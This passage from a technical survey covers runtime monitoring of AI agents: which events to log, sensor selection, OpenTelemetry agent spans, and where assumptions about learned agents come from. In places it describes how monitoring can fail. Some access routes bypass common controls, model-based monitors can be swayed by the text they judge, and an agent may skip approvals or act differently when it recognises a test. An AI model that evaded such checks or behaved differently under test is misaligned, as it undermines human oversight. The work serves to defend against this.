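An assumption that an event will occur also helps little if the monitor cannot recognise what the event shows. Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, consider a monitor that starts in the middle of a run and has to determine which process holds which lock. If the monitor sees all later events, the next event for a lock shows whether a process held it at the start. A release means that the lock was held, and an acquisition means that it was free. Neither event is guaranteed to occur, so assumptions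 help. If processes eventually release every lock they hold, the monitor will eventually identify all locks held at the start. If every free lock is eventually acquired, it will also identify those that were free.

Gorostiaga and Sánchez then hide some events. They conclude that if the monitor cannot see acquisitions, the assumption about releases still lets it identify the locks held at the start. This does not follow under the joint criterion. Unless the release is the first entry, a process may have acquired the lock unseen after monitoring began and then released it. The lock may therefore have been free at the start, even if every process releases its locks. Hiding releases causes the same problem, because an acquisition may follow a release that the monitor did not see.

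Losing events can prevent a verdict that a complete record would guarantee. The requirement X log says that the second event must be a log entry, so the second event of a complete record always decides it. After a loss, the second event received may be the third event of the run, so without further knowledge no record decides the requirement.

Engineers can often create knowledge of the channel. For example, *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* recommends adding a recipient identifier and a cryptographic hash to each message, so that the receiver can detect tampering and misdelivery. Engineers can also create facts about the system, such as receipts, by changing the tool server rather than the agent.

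### The least knowledge that suffices

As shown earlier, a requirement that is not classically monitorable has no weakest assumption that makes it monitorable. But if we fix the channel and the monitor's output for every record, there is a unique weakest assumption that makes the monitor's verdicts correct. It excludes exactly those behaviours for which the channel could produce a record on which the monitor gives a wrong verdict.

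For example, a monitor can decide (¬delete) W approve by the first sign to arrive, over a channel that can lose up to k events in a row. If receipts never occur without their action, the monitor gives a wrong verdict only when the channel loses every early sign of the action that came first and then delivers a sign of the other. The weakest assumption that rules this out is that, in any run with both actions, k + 1 successive signs of the one that came first precede the first sign of the other. This assumption does not require receipts for later approvals and deletions, or any receipts in runs where only one of the two actions occurs.

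We can also fix the system and look for the weakest sufficient channel guarantee. With one receipt per action, the channel may lose any number of events, provided that it never loses all the early signs of the first action and then delivers a sign of the other. This guarantee is weaker than never losing two successive events, but the channel would have to treat some events differently, for example by resending approvals and deletions until the monitor confirms them.

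If both the system and the channel can change, there is no unique minimum set of guarantees. A complete record without receipts is enough, and so is one receipt per action over a channel that never loses two successive events. The choice depends on which guarantee the engineer can establish and check, since the first option requires more of the channel and the second requires more of the system.

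## Choosing which events to record

Receipts make a requirement easier to check, but each additional kind of record has a drawback, such as using processor time or storage or reducing a user's privacy. An engineer therefore has to choose which events to log, which in fault diagnosis is called the sensor-selection problem. Its input is a plant, a fault, a set of candidate events and a cost for each candidate. A solution is a lowest-cost set of candidates such that the fault is diagnosable when the log contains exactly these events. As with the patterns described earlier, the fault may be a violation of a temporal requirement.

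### An agent with six tool events

Suppose an agent tidies up a file store through a tool server, and the log could record six events: *list* (the agent lists a directory), *ask*, *approve*, *backup*, *delete* and *notify* (the agent tells the files' owner). Normally the agent asks a person for permission, and if the person approves, the server makes a backup, checks it, and deletes the files only if the backup is complete. A force option skips the approval and the check, and the agent may use it whether or not it has asked. Every session ends within a step limit, and the log always records *ended*, with no overhead.

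The two requirements are (¬delete) W approve and G(delete → F notify). Apart from *list*, which may occur at any time or not at all, a session contains one of nine sequences.

| Sequence | Deletion without approval | Deletion without notice |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| ask | no | no |
| ask, approve, backup | no | no |
| ask, approve, backup, delete | no | yes |
| ask, approve, backup, delete, notify | no | no |
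| backup, delete | yes | yes |
| backup, delete, notify | yes | no |
| ask, backup, delete | yes | yes |
| ask, backup, delete, notify | yes | no |

A set of events suffices for a requirement if no violating session has the same log as a complying one. The fourth and eighth sequences differ only in *approve*, so every set that suffices for the first requirement contains *approve*. Each such set must also contain *backup* or *delete*, because otherwise a forced deletion without a notice would have the same log as a session in which nothing happened. Checking the other pairs in the same way gives the following result.

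| Requirement | Minimal sets | Sufficient sets out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| approval before deletion | {approve, backup} and {approve, delete} | 24 |
| notice after deletion | {delete, notify} | 16 |
| both | {approve, delete, notify} | 8 |

For the first requirement, recording *backup* is better than recording *delete*, because a backup without an approval always leads to a forced deletion, so the monitor can reach the verdict one event earlier. For the second requirement, *backup* cannot replace *delete*, because the server may cancel an approved deletion after the backup.

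The engineer should choose one set of events for both requirements together. If the server logs one *delete* per file but only one *backup* per session, {approve, backup} produces fewer log entries for the first requirement. Adding {delete, notify} for the second then gives four events to record, although three are enough for both.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

Recording an additional event never makes a diagnosable fault undiagnosable. If two runs have the same log when the event is recorded, erasing it from both logs leaves them identical. Recording the event can therefore only separate runs that previously had the same log.

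This makes it easy to find a minimal set, one from which no event can be dropped. A designer can start with all candidates, check that the fault is diagnosable, and then try dropping each event in turn, keeping it only if the fault would otherwise stop being diagnosable. One pass is enough, because a necessary event remains necessary after others are dropped. With six candidates, this takes seven runs of a diagnosability test such as the twin plant. The result depends on the order, so it makes sense to start with the events that take the most resources to record. For the first requirement above, trying to drop *delete* before *backup* leaves {approve, backup}, and the opposite order leaves {approve, delete}.

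A minimal set can still be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a fault can take any of 100 paths, each of which leaves one record at the firewall and one at a tool that no other path uses. Recording the firewall event is enough, but if the search drops this event first, it ends with 100 tool events.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard in general. Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is NP-complete. A generalisation of the firewall example shows why. If each path of the fault produces a collection of events, and fault-free runs produce none of those events, then a set suffices exactly when it contains at least one event from every collection. Choosing the fewest such events is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete.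 One can turn any instance of that problem into a plant of this kind, so a fast algorithm for sensor selection would also solve the hitting-set problem quickly.

Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz, in *Approximating the minimal sensor selection for supervisory control* (2006), study how to choose sensors for a controller that has to restrict the plant's behaviour. They conclude that most likely no fast algorithm can always find even a good approximation to the minimal set. For an agent, however, the number of event types may be small. With 20 candidates there are about a million sets, and a computer can test them all if the model is small.

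An event can also be recorded in less detail instead of being omitted. *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation* (Jiang, Kumar and Garcia, 2003) selects an observation mask, which may merge several events into one. For example, a log might record that the agent used a file tool without recording whether it listed or deleted files. *Optimal sensor selection for diagnosability enforcement of discrete event systems* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly relabels the events of a Petri net to make an undiagnosable system diagnosable.

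### When more events do not help

The argument for recording more applies to diagnosability and to the verdict on each run, but not to monitorability. Consider the requirement F report ∨ GF heartbeat, and suppose the agent starts in one of two modes, only one of which lets it file a report. If the log omits the mode, a report always seems possible, so the requirement is monitorable. If the log shows that the agent cannot file a report, the requirement depends only on whether heartbeats recur forever. That cannot be determined from a finite log, so the requirement is not monitorable. As with the sandbox proof discussed earlier, no run loses a verdict because of the added knowledge.

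Recording additional events can do harm if the log must also keep a secret, because opacity becomes harder to preserve as the observer sees more. But a minimal set leaves no margin for lost records, because each of its events separates at least one pair of runs that the others do not. With {approve, delete}, losing the only *approve* makes an approved deletion look like a violation. *Selecting Observation Platforms for Optimized Anomaly Detectability under Unreliable Partial Observations* (Lin, Garcia and Yoo, 2011) addresses how to choose sensors when observations are unreliable.

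### Switching sensors on and off

A dynamic observer decides after each observation which events to watch next. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) reviews the theory, which the two developed with Altisen in 2007. In their first example, the sequence *a, b* reveals a fault. An observer with a fixed set of events must watch for both throughout, while a dynamic observer halves the energy use by watching only for *a*, then switching that sensor off and watching only for *b*.

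In the agent example, a fixed log for both requirements must record three events. A dynamic observer needs to watch for at most two at a time. It can start with *approve* and *delete*, stop watching for *approve* once it has seen one, and watch only for *notify* after a deletion.

Formally, an observer is an automaton in which each state has a set of events to watch. An event outside the current set leaves the state unchanged. To test whether a given observer is enough for diagnosis, one combines it with the plant and makes each event unobservable wherever the observer is not watching for it. The usual diagnosability test then works on the combination and takes polynomial time.

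Finding a good observer can be modelled as a two-player game. The construction fixes the number k of steps within which the observer must detect the fault, and uses two copies of the plant, one of which can perform only fault-free runs.

1. Player 1 chooses the set of events to watch.
2. Player 2 moves the copies. An event outside the set moves one copy alone. An event in the set must occur in both copies together, and then Player 1 chooses a new set.
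3. Player 2 wins if the other copy gets k steps past a fault. The two runs then have the same log, although only one contains the fault.

Player 1 wins by preventing this forever. It sees only the events it watches, so it must make the same choice whenever the log is the same. Cassez and Tripakis show that the winning strategies that meet this condition correspond exactly to the observers that detect every fault within k steps.

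Solving the game yields the most permissive observer, which lists, for every history, all sets that Player 1 can safely choose next. Constructing it can take time exponential in the size of the plant and in k, and doubly exponential in the number of candidate events. The list can also be used to compute the observer with the lowest average number of active sensors per step in the worst long run. When Cassez and Tripakis wrote the review, they had no method for finding all observers that detect the fault within some bound if k is not fixed in advance.

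*Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) extends the game to plants with clocks, provided the observer's resources are bounded. *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems* (Yin and Lafortune) generalises the most permissive observer to a class of properties that includes predictability and opacity.

Dynamic observation saves the most where sensors use scarce power or bandwidth. Its drawback for an audit log is that it uses the model to decide what not to record. In the agent example, the observer stops watching for *delete* after the first deletion because the model rules out a second one in the same session. If a second deletion occurred anyway, the log would not show it. A fixed log that includes *delete* would record it and reveal that the model was wrong.

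### Removing needless instrumentation

In software, a tool inserts calls to the monitor into the program, and these calls serve as the sensors. In *Clara*, Bodden, Lam and Hendren reduce the number of these calls by analysing the program before it runs. They select locations in the code rather than types of event, so the tool may monitor one call to *write* and ignore another.

Their example is the rule that a program must not write to a closed connection. The program writes to connection 1, closes it twice, writes to it again, closes it once more, and then writes to connection 2. Only the second write to connection 1 breaks the rule. The monitor doesn't need the first write, which doesn't change its state; the last close, which has no effect because no write to connection 1 follows; or the write to connection 2, which was never closed. It needs one of the first two closes but not both, so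 an analysis that removes one must check again before it removes the other, as in the search for a minimal set.

Clara must keep a call if omitting it could make the monitor miss a violation or raise a false alarm on some run. This can't be determined exactly without predicting the program's inputs, so Clara uses three approximations that err on the side of keeping calls. The first tests whether the program contains all the kinds of events that a violation requires. The second tests whether these events can concern the same object. The third follows the program's control flow and divides the monitor's states into those from which the rest of the run will, may or won't reach a violation. If a call can only move the monitor between states in the same class, Clara removes it.

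Bodden and colleagues combined twelve rules with ten benchmark programs in Java. Of the 120 combinations, 109 needed at least one call to the monitor. In 74 of these, Clara removed every call, proving that the program can never break the rule. Monitoring measurably slowed the program in 37 combinations before the analysis and in 13 after it. The table gives the additional running time in some of the more extreme cases.

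| Program | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| antlr | no use of a reader after its stream closes | 30,218% | 0% |
| antlr | no use of a writer after its stream closes | 37,862% | 36% |
| pmd | no update of a collection while iterating over it | 2,811% | 524% |
| bloat | call hasNext before next | 329% | 258% |
| pmd | no update of a map while iterating over it | over an hour | over an hour |

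The method works poorly for programs that load code or select methods at run time, because the analysis has to allow for many possible behaviours. Agent software that looks up tools by name at run time would probably cause the same difficulty. *Partially evaluating finite-state runtime monitors ahead of time* (2012) describes a later version of Clara with four analyses, which can sometimes also prove that a violation exists.

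### Sampling without missing a change

A monitor can also read the program's variables at fixed intervals instead of reacting to each event. This makes its interruptions predictable, which matters in systems with strict deadlines. But a variable may change twice between two readings, in which case the monitor misses the intermediate value.

Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister, in *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, compute how long a monitor can wait between readings of a program's variables. They label each step in the program's control-flow graph with its shortest possible execution time, then find the shortest time between two instructions that change a relevant variable. If the monitor reads the variables at this interval, at most one change can occur between readings. They prove that the monitor then gives the same verdicts as one that sees every state, for all LTL formulas without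 the operator X ("next"). X is excluded because several steps may pass between readings, so the monitor can't tell whether something happened in the very next step.

The safe interval is often short. In one example from Bonakdarpour and colleagues, two successive instructions change relevant variables, so the monitor has to take a reading after every time unit. To lengthen the interval, the program can store some changes in a small history that the monitor reads later. Finding the fewest changes to store for a given interval is again NP-complete, and the researchers solve it with integer linear programming. On a benchmark suite for real-time systems, they report bounded overhead and negligible additional memory. Monitors that react to every event caused bursts of interruptions, and in some cases the program ran faster with sampling than with such a monitor.

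For an agent, a rate limit could provide the minimum time between changes. If the tool server performs at most one file operation per second, a monitor that inspects the files every second will not miss a file that the agent creates and then deletes. Without the limit, both operations could fall between two inspections.

### What agent logs contain today

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes conventions for logging AI agents. The basic record is a span, which describes one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", so the format may still change. In the version available in spring 2026, the predefined operations were creating or invoking an agent, executing a tool, retrieving data, computing embeddings and three kinds of content generation. According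 to an account of the changes by the software company Greptime (2026), release 1.41 added the invocation of workflows and required the name of a tool span to include the tool's name.

Spans can also record the agent's version, the model, the number of tokens and a conversation identifier. A monitor needs this identifier to avoid matching an approval in one session with a deletion in another. Recording message text is opt-in.

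The predefined operations do not include approval by a person. In the example with six events, every sufficient set for the first requirement contains *approve*, so recording the other five events would not be enough. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a commentary on the conventions, makes the related criticism that the agent's name and version identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it to act. The table applies the conventions to several requirements.

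| Requirement | Relevant record | Can the standard spans settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| never delete a file | execution of a tool | a violation, if deletion has its own tool |
| notify the owner after each deletion | two tool executions and the end of the session | yes, if both actions have their own tools |
| no deletion before approval | tool execution and approval | no, unless the approval also goes through a tool |
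| stay within a token budget | token counts | yes, if every span includes them, which is only recommended |
| never send a secret to an outsider | content of messages | no, unless someone enables the content and can recognise secrets in it |

These answers assume that no relevant span is missing. They also depend on how the engineer divides the agent's abilities into tools. If the agent lists and deletes files through the same command-line tool, the tool's name doesn't distinguish the two events, as with a mask that merges them, so the monitor also needs the arguments of each call.

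To detect deletions, a monitor should use the span for the tool's execution rather than the span for the call to the model. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the model-call span covers the model's request for a tool call. The server may refuse that request or fail to carry it out, so the request doesn't establish that anything was deleted.

The first requirement in the agent example therefore needs an addition to the standard log. The tool server could either handle approvals through a separate tool, whose executions would appear as ordinary spans, or write its own record of each approval. The second option also prevents the agent from altering the record, as the discussion of incomplete evidence requires. If the server numbers approvals and deletions in a single sequence, a missing approval record leaves a gap that can be detected once a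 later record arrives.

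## Where assumptions about learned agents come from

The earlier examples used a script, a server or a machine whose rules someone could write down. The neural network that chooses an AI agent's tool calls has no such readable rules, and inspecting its weights does not reveal which traces it can produce. To get an assumption A about such an agent, an engineer can restrict it from outside, prove something about it, learn a model from its recorded runs, or rely on a statement by its developer or by the agent itself. These sources differ mainly in what happens when the network behaves unexpectedly.

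### Limits enforced from outside

Suppose the tool server carries out a deletion only if a person has approved it. If *delete* stands for a completed deletion, every run then satisfies (¬delete) W approve, whatever the network proposes. To derive an assumption of this kind, an engineer works in three steps:

1. List the effects that matter, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders.
2. Find every route by which the agent can cause each effect, and put a check on each route.
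3. Let A contain every trace that the checks allow, with the network free to propose any action at any time.

The result is an over-approximation because it assumes nothing about the network. Retraining or replacing the network does not affect A. However, the events must be effects, not requests. The network can still request a deletion that nobody approved, so the same formula about requests would be a false assumption.

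A requirement that the server enforces needs no monitor, but knowing that it holds can help to monitor other requirements. If the server ends every session after 50 tool calls, a monitor can reach a verdict on "every request is eventually acknowledged" in every run, as shown earlier. A workflow graph similarly restricts the order of steps. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, describes permitted control-flow graphs that block unauthorised transitions between agents. Physical limits, such as how fast a heater can warm water, hold without software to enforce them, though replacing a part can change them.

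All this depends on whether the enforcement works. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies three classic criteria for a security monitor to AI agents. Every relevant access must go through the check, the agent must be unable to modify the check, and the check must be simple enough to verify. An instruction in the prompt fails these criteria because it works only if the network follows it. A check outside the network can meet them, but only for the access routes it covers.

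Controls often don't cover every route from an agent's decision to its effect. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) distinguishes 15 such routes and concludes that five of them bypass every common type of control outside the operating-system kernel. The workload exercised only four of the routes, so most of this result comes from analysing the designs. Controls in the kernel cover far more routes, but they don't record the content of the actions. An engineer who uses a gateway's rules as an assumption should therefore apply them only to actions that must pass through the gateway.

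Several recent tools check agents' events against formal rules. *VIGIL* (2026) records tool calls in a sandbox and uses a solver for logical formulas to check the order of the calls and the values that flow between them. It assumes this record is complete, so it cannot detect what happens inside an opaque script the agent runs. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) translates messages and tool calls into events labelled with the type of personal data and the purpose of its use, then checks them against rules from the GDPR, the European data protection law. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) proposes agent runtime verification that is not tied to a single specification language. Other monitors can treat such a tool's rules as enforced assumptions if the tool blocks violations, but not if it only reports them.

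### Checks that sometimes fail

Some limits depend on a component that makes mistakes, such as a classifier that looks for secrets in outgoing messages. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that when a monitor is itself a model, the text it judges can influence it. At best, such a check supports an assumption that holds with some probability.

Adding a second check helps less when it tends to miss the same things as the first. Suppose each of two scanners misses one percent of secrets. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 percent of secrets. If they fail on the same messages, both miss one percent, and the second scanner adds nothing. Unless it is known how the errors correlate, the only safe upper bound is one percent.

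Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute such bounds for whole policies. They take each component's failure probability as given and look for the correlation between failures that makes a violation most likely. They report a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods on benchmarks for terminal and tool-calling agents. The bound holds for any correlation, but only if the failure probabilities are correct, and these can change under attack. For example, a scanner that misses one percent of ordinary secrets may miss far more if somebody disguises them.

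### Proofs about the code around the model

An agent also contains ordinary code that reads the network's output, calls tools and decides when to stop. Engineers can analyse this code without understanding the network:

1. Keep the surrounding code and replace each call to the network with an arbitrary choice among all outputs that the code could receive.
2. Allow every possible reply from the tools and the environment as well.
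3. Have a model checker or a static analysis examine all the resulting runs.

If a property holds on all these runs, it holds with any network. For example, if the main loop increases a counter before each tool call and exits at 50, the analysis can prove that the loop makes at most 50 calls per session. The proof remains valid after retraining but not after a change to the loop, and it does not cover background processes started by the agent.

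This idea is older than language models. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) checked the decision code of autonomous systems against every input the code could receive. For an adaptive cruise control, these inputs included the driver braking and accelerating at the same time. Like the impossible runs in a control-flow graph, such inputs can prevent a proof but cannot make one wrong. They also enlarge the search, which limited the size of the systems the method could handle.

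One can verify a protocol for a group of agents and then enforce it. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates a protocol for agents that share resources, uses a model checker to search it for errors such as deadlocks, and repairs it after each counterexample. It then turns the verified protocol into a prompt for each agent, and a separate monitor enforces the permitted topology at run time. Xia, Li and colleagues evaluated the method on 48 tasks from 16 families of scenarios. The monitor is essential because agents may ignore their prompts. It also determines how much of the proof applies to the running system. If the proof relies on the order of messages but the monitor enforces only who may communicate with whom, the agents can still deadlock.

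### Proofs about the network itself

For small networks that control machines, one can sometimes prove a property of the network's output. The usual question is whether the output stays within safe limits for every input in a given range. The following invented network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose y must not exceed 1.5. A simple method passes intervals through the network. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2, which does not prove the limit. This bound is loose because the calculation does not account for h₂ falling as h₁ rises, which keeps y at 1. Splitting the input range tightens the bound. For x between 0 and 0.5, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and h₂ between 0.5 and 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same bound, which proves the limit.

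Splitting takes much more computation for larger networks. Halving the range of each of n inputs creates 2ⁿ cases, as does treating each of n hidden units as either active or inactive. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, notes that verifying neural networks is NP-hard and that exhaustive verification is infeasible at the scale of modern language models. Conditions are also harder to specify for a language model than for the small controller. "The output is at most 1.5" is a precise condition on a number, but nobody has a formula for all texts that mislead an agent into deleting a file.

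A completed proof is certain for the network and input range it covers. Retraining changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies. An assumption about traces also requires a model of how the machine responds to the network's outputs, and that model must be justified separately.

### Automata learned from recorded runs

When nobody can prove what a network will do, engineers can record what it does. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build an automaton from recorded sessions as follows:

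1. Reduce each message or tool call to a short label, such as *search* or *edit*.
2. Put all sessions into a tree in which sessions with the same beginning share a path.
3. Merge all nodes that follow the same label. After *search, edit, search*, for example, the automaton is in the same state as after the first *search*.
4. Delete each transition that occurred only once in all the recordings, unless it is the only way to leave its state.

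The automaton has one state per label plus an initial state. Apart from the deletions, it allows exactly those sequences in which each label has followed the previous one in some recording. On twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states. On the eight with real runs and outcome labels, the automata consumed on average at least 99.7 percent of a new session's events during replay.

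This percentage can be high even when some sessions leave the automaton. If one session in a hundred leaves it halfway through and replay stops there, the average is 99.5 percent. For a monitor that uses the automaton as its assumption, the important number is the share of sessions that leave it at any point, which is one percent in this example.

Cho and colleagues also calculate how many recordings are enough to observe every transition. Suppose there are r transitions, each occurs in a session with probability at least p, and the sessions are independent samples from the same distribution. The probability that N sessions all miss a given transition is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that they miss at least one of the r transitions is therefore at most r(1 − p)ᴺ, which is below δ if

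N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ).

For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 693 sessions. The calculation treats a transition as found after one occurrence, but step 4 may delete a transition seen only once. If each transition occurs at most once per session, the same argument gives about 920 sessions to observe every transition at least twice.

The larger problem is that nobody knows p in advance. A transition that occurs in one session out of a thousand has a 50 percent chance of being absent from all 693 recordings. Even if it appears in one, step 4 will probably remove it. Yet rare actions, such as an unapproved deletion, are often the ones a monitor has to detect.

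*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) merges nodes differently. A language model first groups similar actions and replies into categories. An algorithm called Alergia then merges two nodes of the tree if the observed continuations after them are statistically similar. The resulting states can therefore reflect earlier events that the last label does not show. The team recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 machines. A smaller language model succeeded in 17 of 60 runs when given hints derived from the learned models, compared with 3 without them. The learned models evidently captured useful strategies, but 20 runs are few to base an assumption on, because a behaviour that occurs in five percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in any of them.

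### Markov models that estimate risk

Other tools estimate how likely a run is to end badly. A Markov chain gives each transition a probability that depends only on the current state. Wang and Wei's ProbGuard, first posted as *Pro2Guard* (2025), learns such a chain for an agent. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe these steps:

1. An expert defines the unsafe states, for example "the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen for ten minutes", and says which transitions are possible at all.
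2. The tool describes each recorded step by whether a few such conditions hold.
3. It counts the transitions between these descriptions and adds one to the count of every possible transition, including those that never occurred.
4. It calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
5. At run time, it warns or stops the agent if this probability falls below a threshold.

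With enough recordings, the estimated probability p̂ differs from the true probability p by at most ε, except with a small probability δ over the choice of recordings:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee required between 530 and 100,000 recordings for the household tasks. For driving, a weaker guarantee that covers only the property in question required between 185 and 1,016. The experiments used 30 per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applied to the models that Wang and Wei tested. Both would also be loose for rare dangers, since a model that meets either one could estimate a 95 percent chance of staying safe when the true chance is 85 percent.

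The warnings were nevertheless useful. Without ProbGuard, a household agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6 percent of cases and completed 59.4 percent of its tasks. At a threshold of 0.9, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1 percent, and the agent still completed 47.7 percent of its tasks. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6 percent, but the agent completed only 10.4 percent of its tasks.

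In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms on the safe runs, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.34 seconds before a collision. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the warning time to almost 24 seconds but caused false alarms in all the safe scenarios.

The guarantee also assumes that the conditions in step 2 capture everything relevant about the past. If an agent becomes careless after several failed attempts, but no condition records these failures, the chain averages careful and careless runs. More recordings make this average more precise, but it stays wrong for both kinds of run.

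AgentGuard instead learns a Markov decision process, which assigns probabilities to the possible results of each tool call but leaves the choice of tool open. After each update, a model checker can calculate the highest probability of success that any way of choosing tools could achieve. Koohestani demonstrated the idea on a program-repair agent but gave no sampling guarantee, and developers had to define the states by hand.

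*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a decision tree that splits situations by how well each split predicts the next tool. The test used 1,000 normal traces from randomised file operations and 1,000 with injected anomalies. TriCEGAR detected unusual lengths and unusual ratios of reads to writes, but it raised many false alarms about the ratios. A planned step to refine the states after such errors was unfinished.

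### Why a learned model is not an over-approximation

Recordings can prove that a behaviour is possible but not that one is impossible, because for any number of recordings, some policy would produce them all with high probability and still behave differently in a rare case. More generally, a theorem by Gold, which Cho and colleagues cite, shows that a learner cannot always identify a set of sequences from examples of its members alone.

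Merging states makes an automaton accept more than the recordings, but still not necessarily everything the agent can do. TriCEGAR treats transitions that have not occurred as absent, so even the highest probability of failure it calculates can be zero when the agent could fail in a new way. ProbGuard's step 3 avoids this for transitions the expert considers possible, if the states they connect both occurred in the recordings. But then the expert's rules, not the recordings, determine what the model excludes.

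Testing a learned automaton on new sessions bounds how often a monitor that uses it gives a wrong verdict. Let η be the probability that a new session does something the automaton does not allow. If a session stays within the automaton, every definite verdict is correct, by the argument for over-approximations, so the probability of a session with a wrong verdict is at most η. One can estimate η with N sessions that were not used to build the automaton. If all of them fit, η is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, since (1 − 3/N)ᴺ is about 0.05. If a thousand such sessions all fit, the limit is about 0.3 percent, without any assumption about the rarest transition.

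The 0.3 percent limit is measured over all sessions, so if the monitor reports a violation in only 0.1 percent of them, every alarm could be wrong. The monitor could also miss every real violation if it gives the verdict true in almost every session, because those violations could all fall within the 0.3 percent. A learned model may therefore be good enough to choose which sessions a person should review, but too weak to prove that a particular session was safe.

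Cho and colleagues' own monitor shows why a high score needs to be compared with a baseline. It predicted which runs of the coding agent would fail after seeing about a third of each run. Of the runs it flagged, 86 percent failed, and it flagged 95.5 percent of all failing runs. Its F1, the standard score that combines these two measures, was 0.904. But 84 percent of all runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914.

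### When test runs differ from deployment

All these guarantees hold only for the distribution that produced the recordings. Suppose an agent skips an approval in two percent of urgent jobs and never in normal ones. If one percent of the test jobs are urgent, 693 test runs have a 13 percent chance of containing a violation. If 30 percent of jobs are urgent after release, the same agent will commit a violation in about six sessions per thousand. ProbGuard samples test inputs uniformly by default, which rarely matches how users behave, but engineers can substitute the real distribution if they know it.

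New tools change which events can occur and how often. Cho and colleagues replayed sessions from one dataset on an automaton built from another, and the automaton consumed at most 51 percent of the events.

Replacing the language model had less effect. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models fitted the runs of each. Cho and colleagues conclude that, within these tasks, the tools, prompts and surrounding software shape the order of steps more than the language model does. If so, part of what the automaton learned may come from limits the software enforces, and an engineer could read that part from the software and rely on it after the model is retrained. However, the labels are too coarse to distinguish two models that make the same sequence of tool calls but delete different files.

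Tests may also misrepresent an agent because the language model recognises them. If a model asks for approval more often when it appears to be in a test, the recordings show only how it behaves in tests. Neither formula above corrects for this, because more test runs only improve the estimate of behaviour in tests, not in actual use. Realistic tests reduce the difference, but an engineer cannot confirm from test runs alone that it is gone. Engineers can compare the test runs with new sessions from actual use, but this means letting the agent act before the evidence is complete.

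Such evidence also becomes outdated. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of validation methods for agents, notes that static testing becomes incomplete once a system adapts in the field, and that research on monitoring addresses this by renewing the evidence during operation. η should therefore be estimated from scratch after each change to the model, prompt or tools.

### Statements about what an agent will do

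A developer may state that an agent never deletes files without asking, or the agent may write this in its plan. Turning the statement into a formula is easy, but the formula is no more reliable than the statement. A sampling bound comes with a probability of being wrong, but a statement has one only if someone has measured how often similar statements turned out to be true. Kekatos and colleagues make an assumption of this kind about their swarm protocol, that its nodes are honest.

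The same caution applies to a model's written reasoning. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that such text mainly describes one run and need not explain the agent's broader strategy. If the reasoning mentions a plan to skip the approval, that is a good reason to look closely at the session. But the absence of such a plan does not rule out any action, so a monitor should not use it to remove traces from A.

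A statement is more useful as a requirement to check than as an assumption. VIGIL does this with third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and code for an agent. It treats each skill as untrusted and checks the tool calls against rules based on the specification that comes with the skill. An agent's plan can also be used as a requirement. If the log records *promise* whenever the agent commits to asking for approval before deleting, a monitor can check G(promise → ((¬delete) W approve)). A violation is also evidence about how far to trust the agent's later promises.

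The table compares the sources. "Certain" means that the assumption holds on every run as long as nothing in the last column has happened.

| Source of the assumption | Guarantee | Reported test | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | certain | five of 15 routes bypass all common controls outside the kernel (Toyoda and colleagues, mostly by analysis) | an unchecked route, a new tool, a faulty check |
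| Check that can fail | upper bound on the probability of a violation | better trade-off on agent benchmarks (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | wrong failure rates |
| Proof about the surrounding code or protocol | certain | 48 coordination tasks (Xia and colleagues) | changed code, an output or reply that the analysis left out |
| Proof about a small network | certain for the inputs covered | infeasible for large language models (Koohestani) | retraining, inputs outside the range |
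| Automaton learned from runs | probable over the sampled distribution | at least 99.7 percent of events in new sessions fitted (Cho and colleagues) | retraining, new tools, a changed task mix, different behaviour in tests |
| Markov model learned from runs | probable error limit, if there are enough recordings and the states capture the relevant past | unsafe behaviour fell from 40.6 to 14.1 percent with warnings (Wang and Wei) | the same changes, or a relevant condition that the states omit |
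| Statement by the developer or the model | none | none | any behaviour that contradicts it |

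## What a monitor can do when its assumption is false

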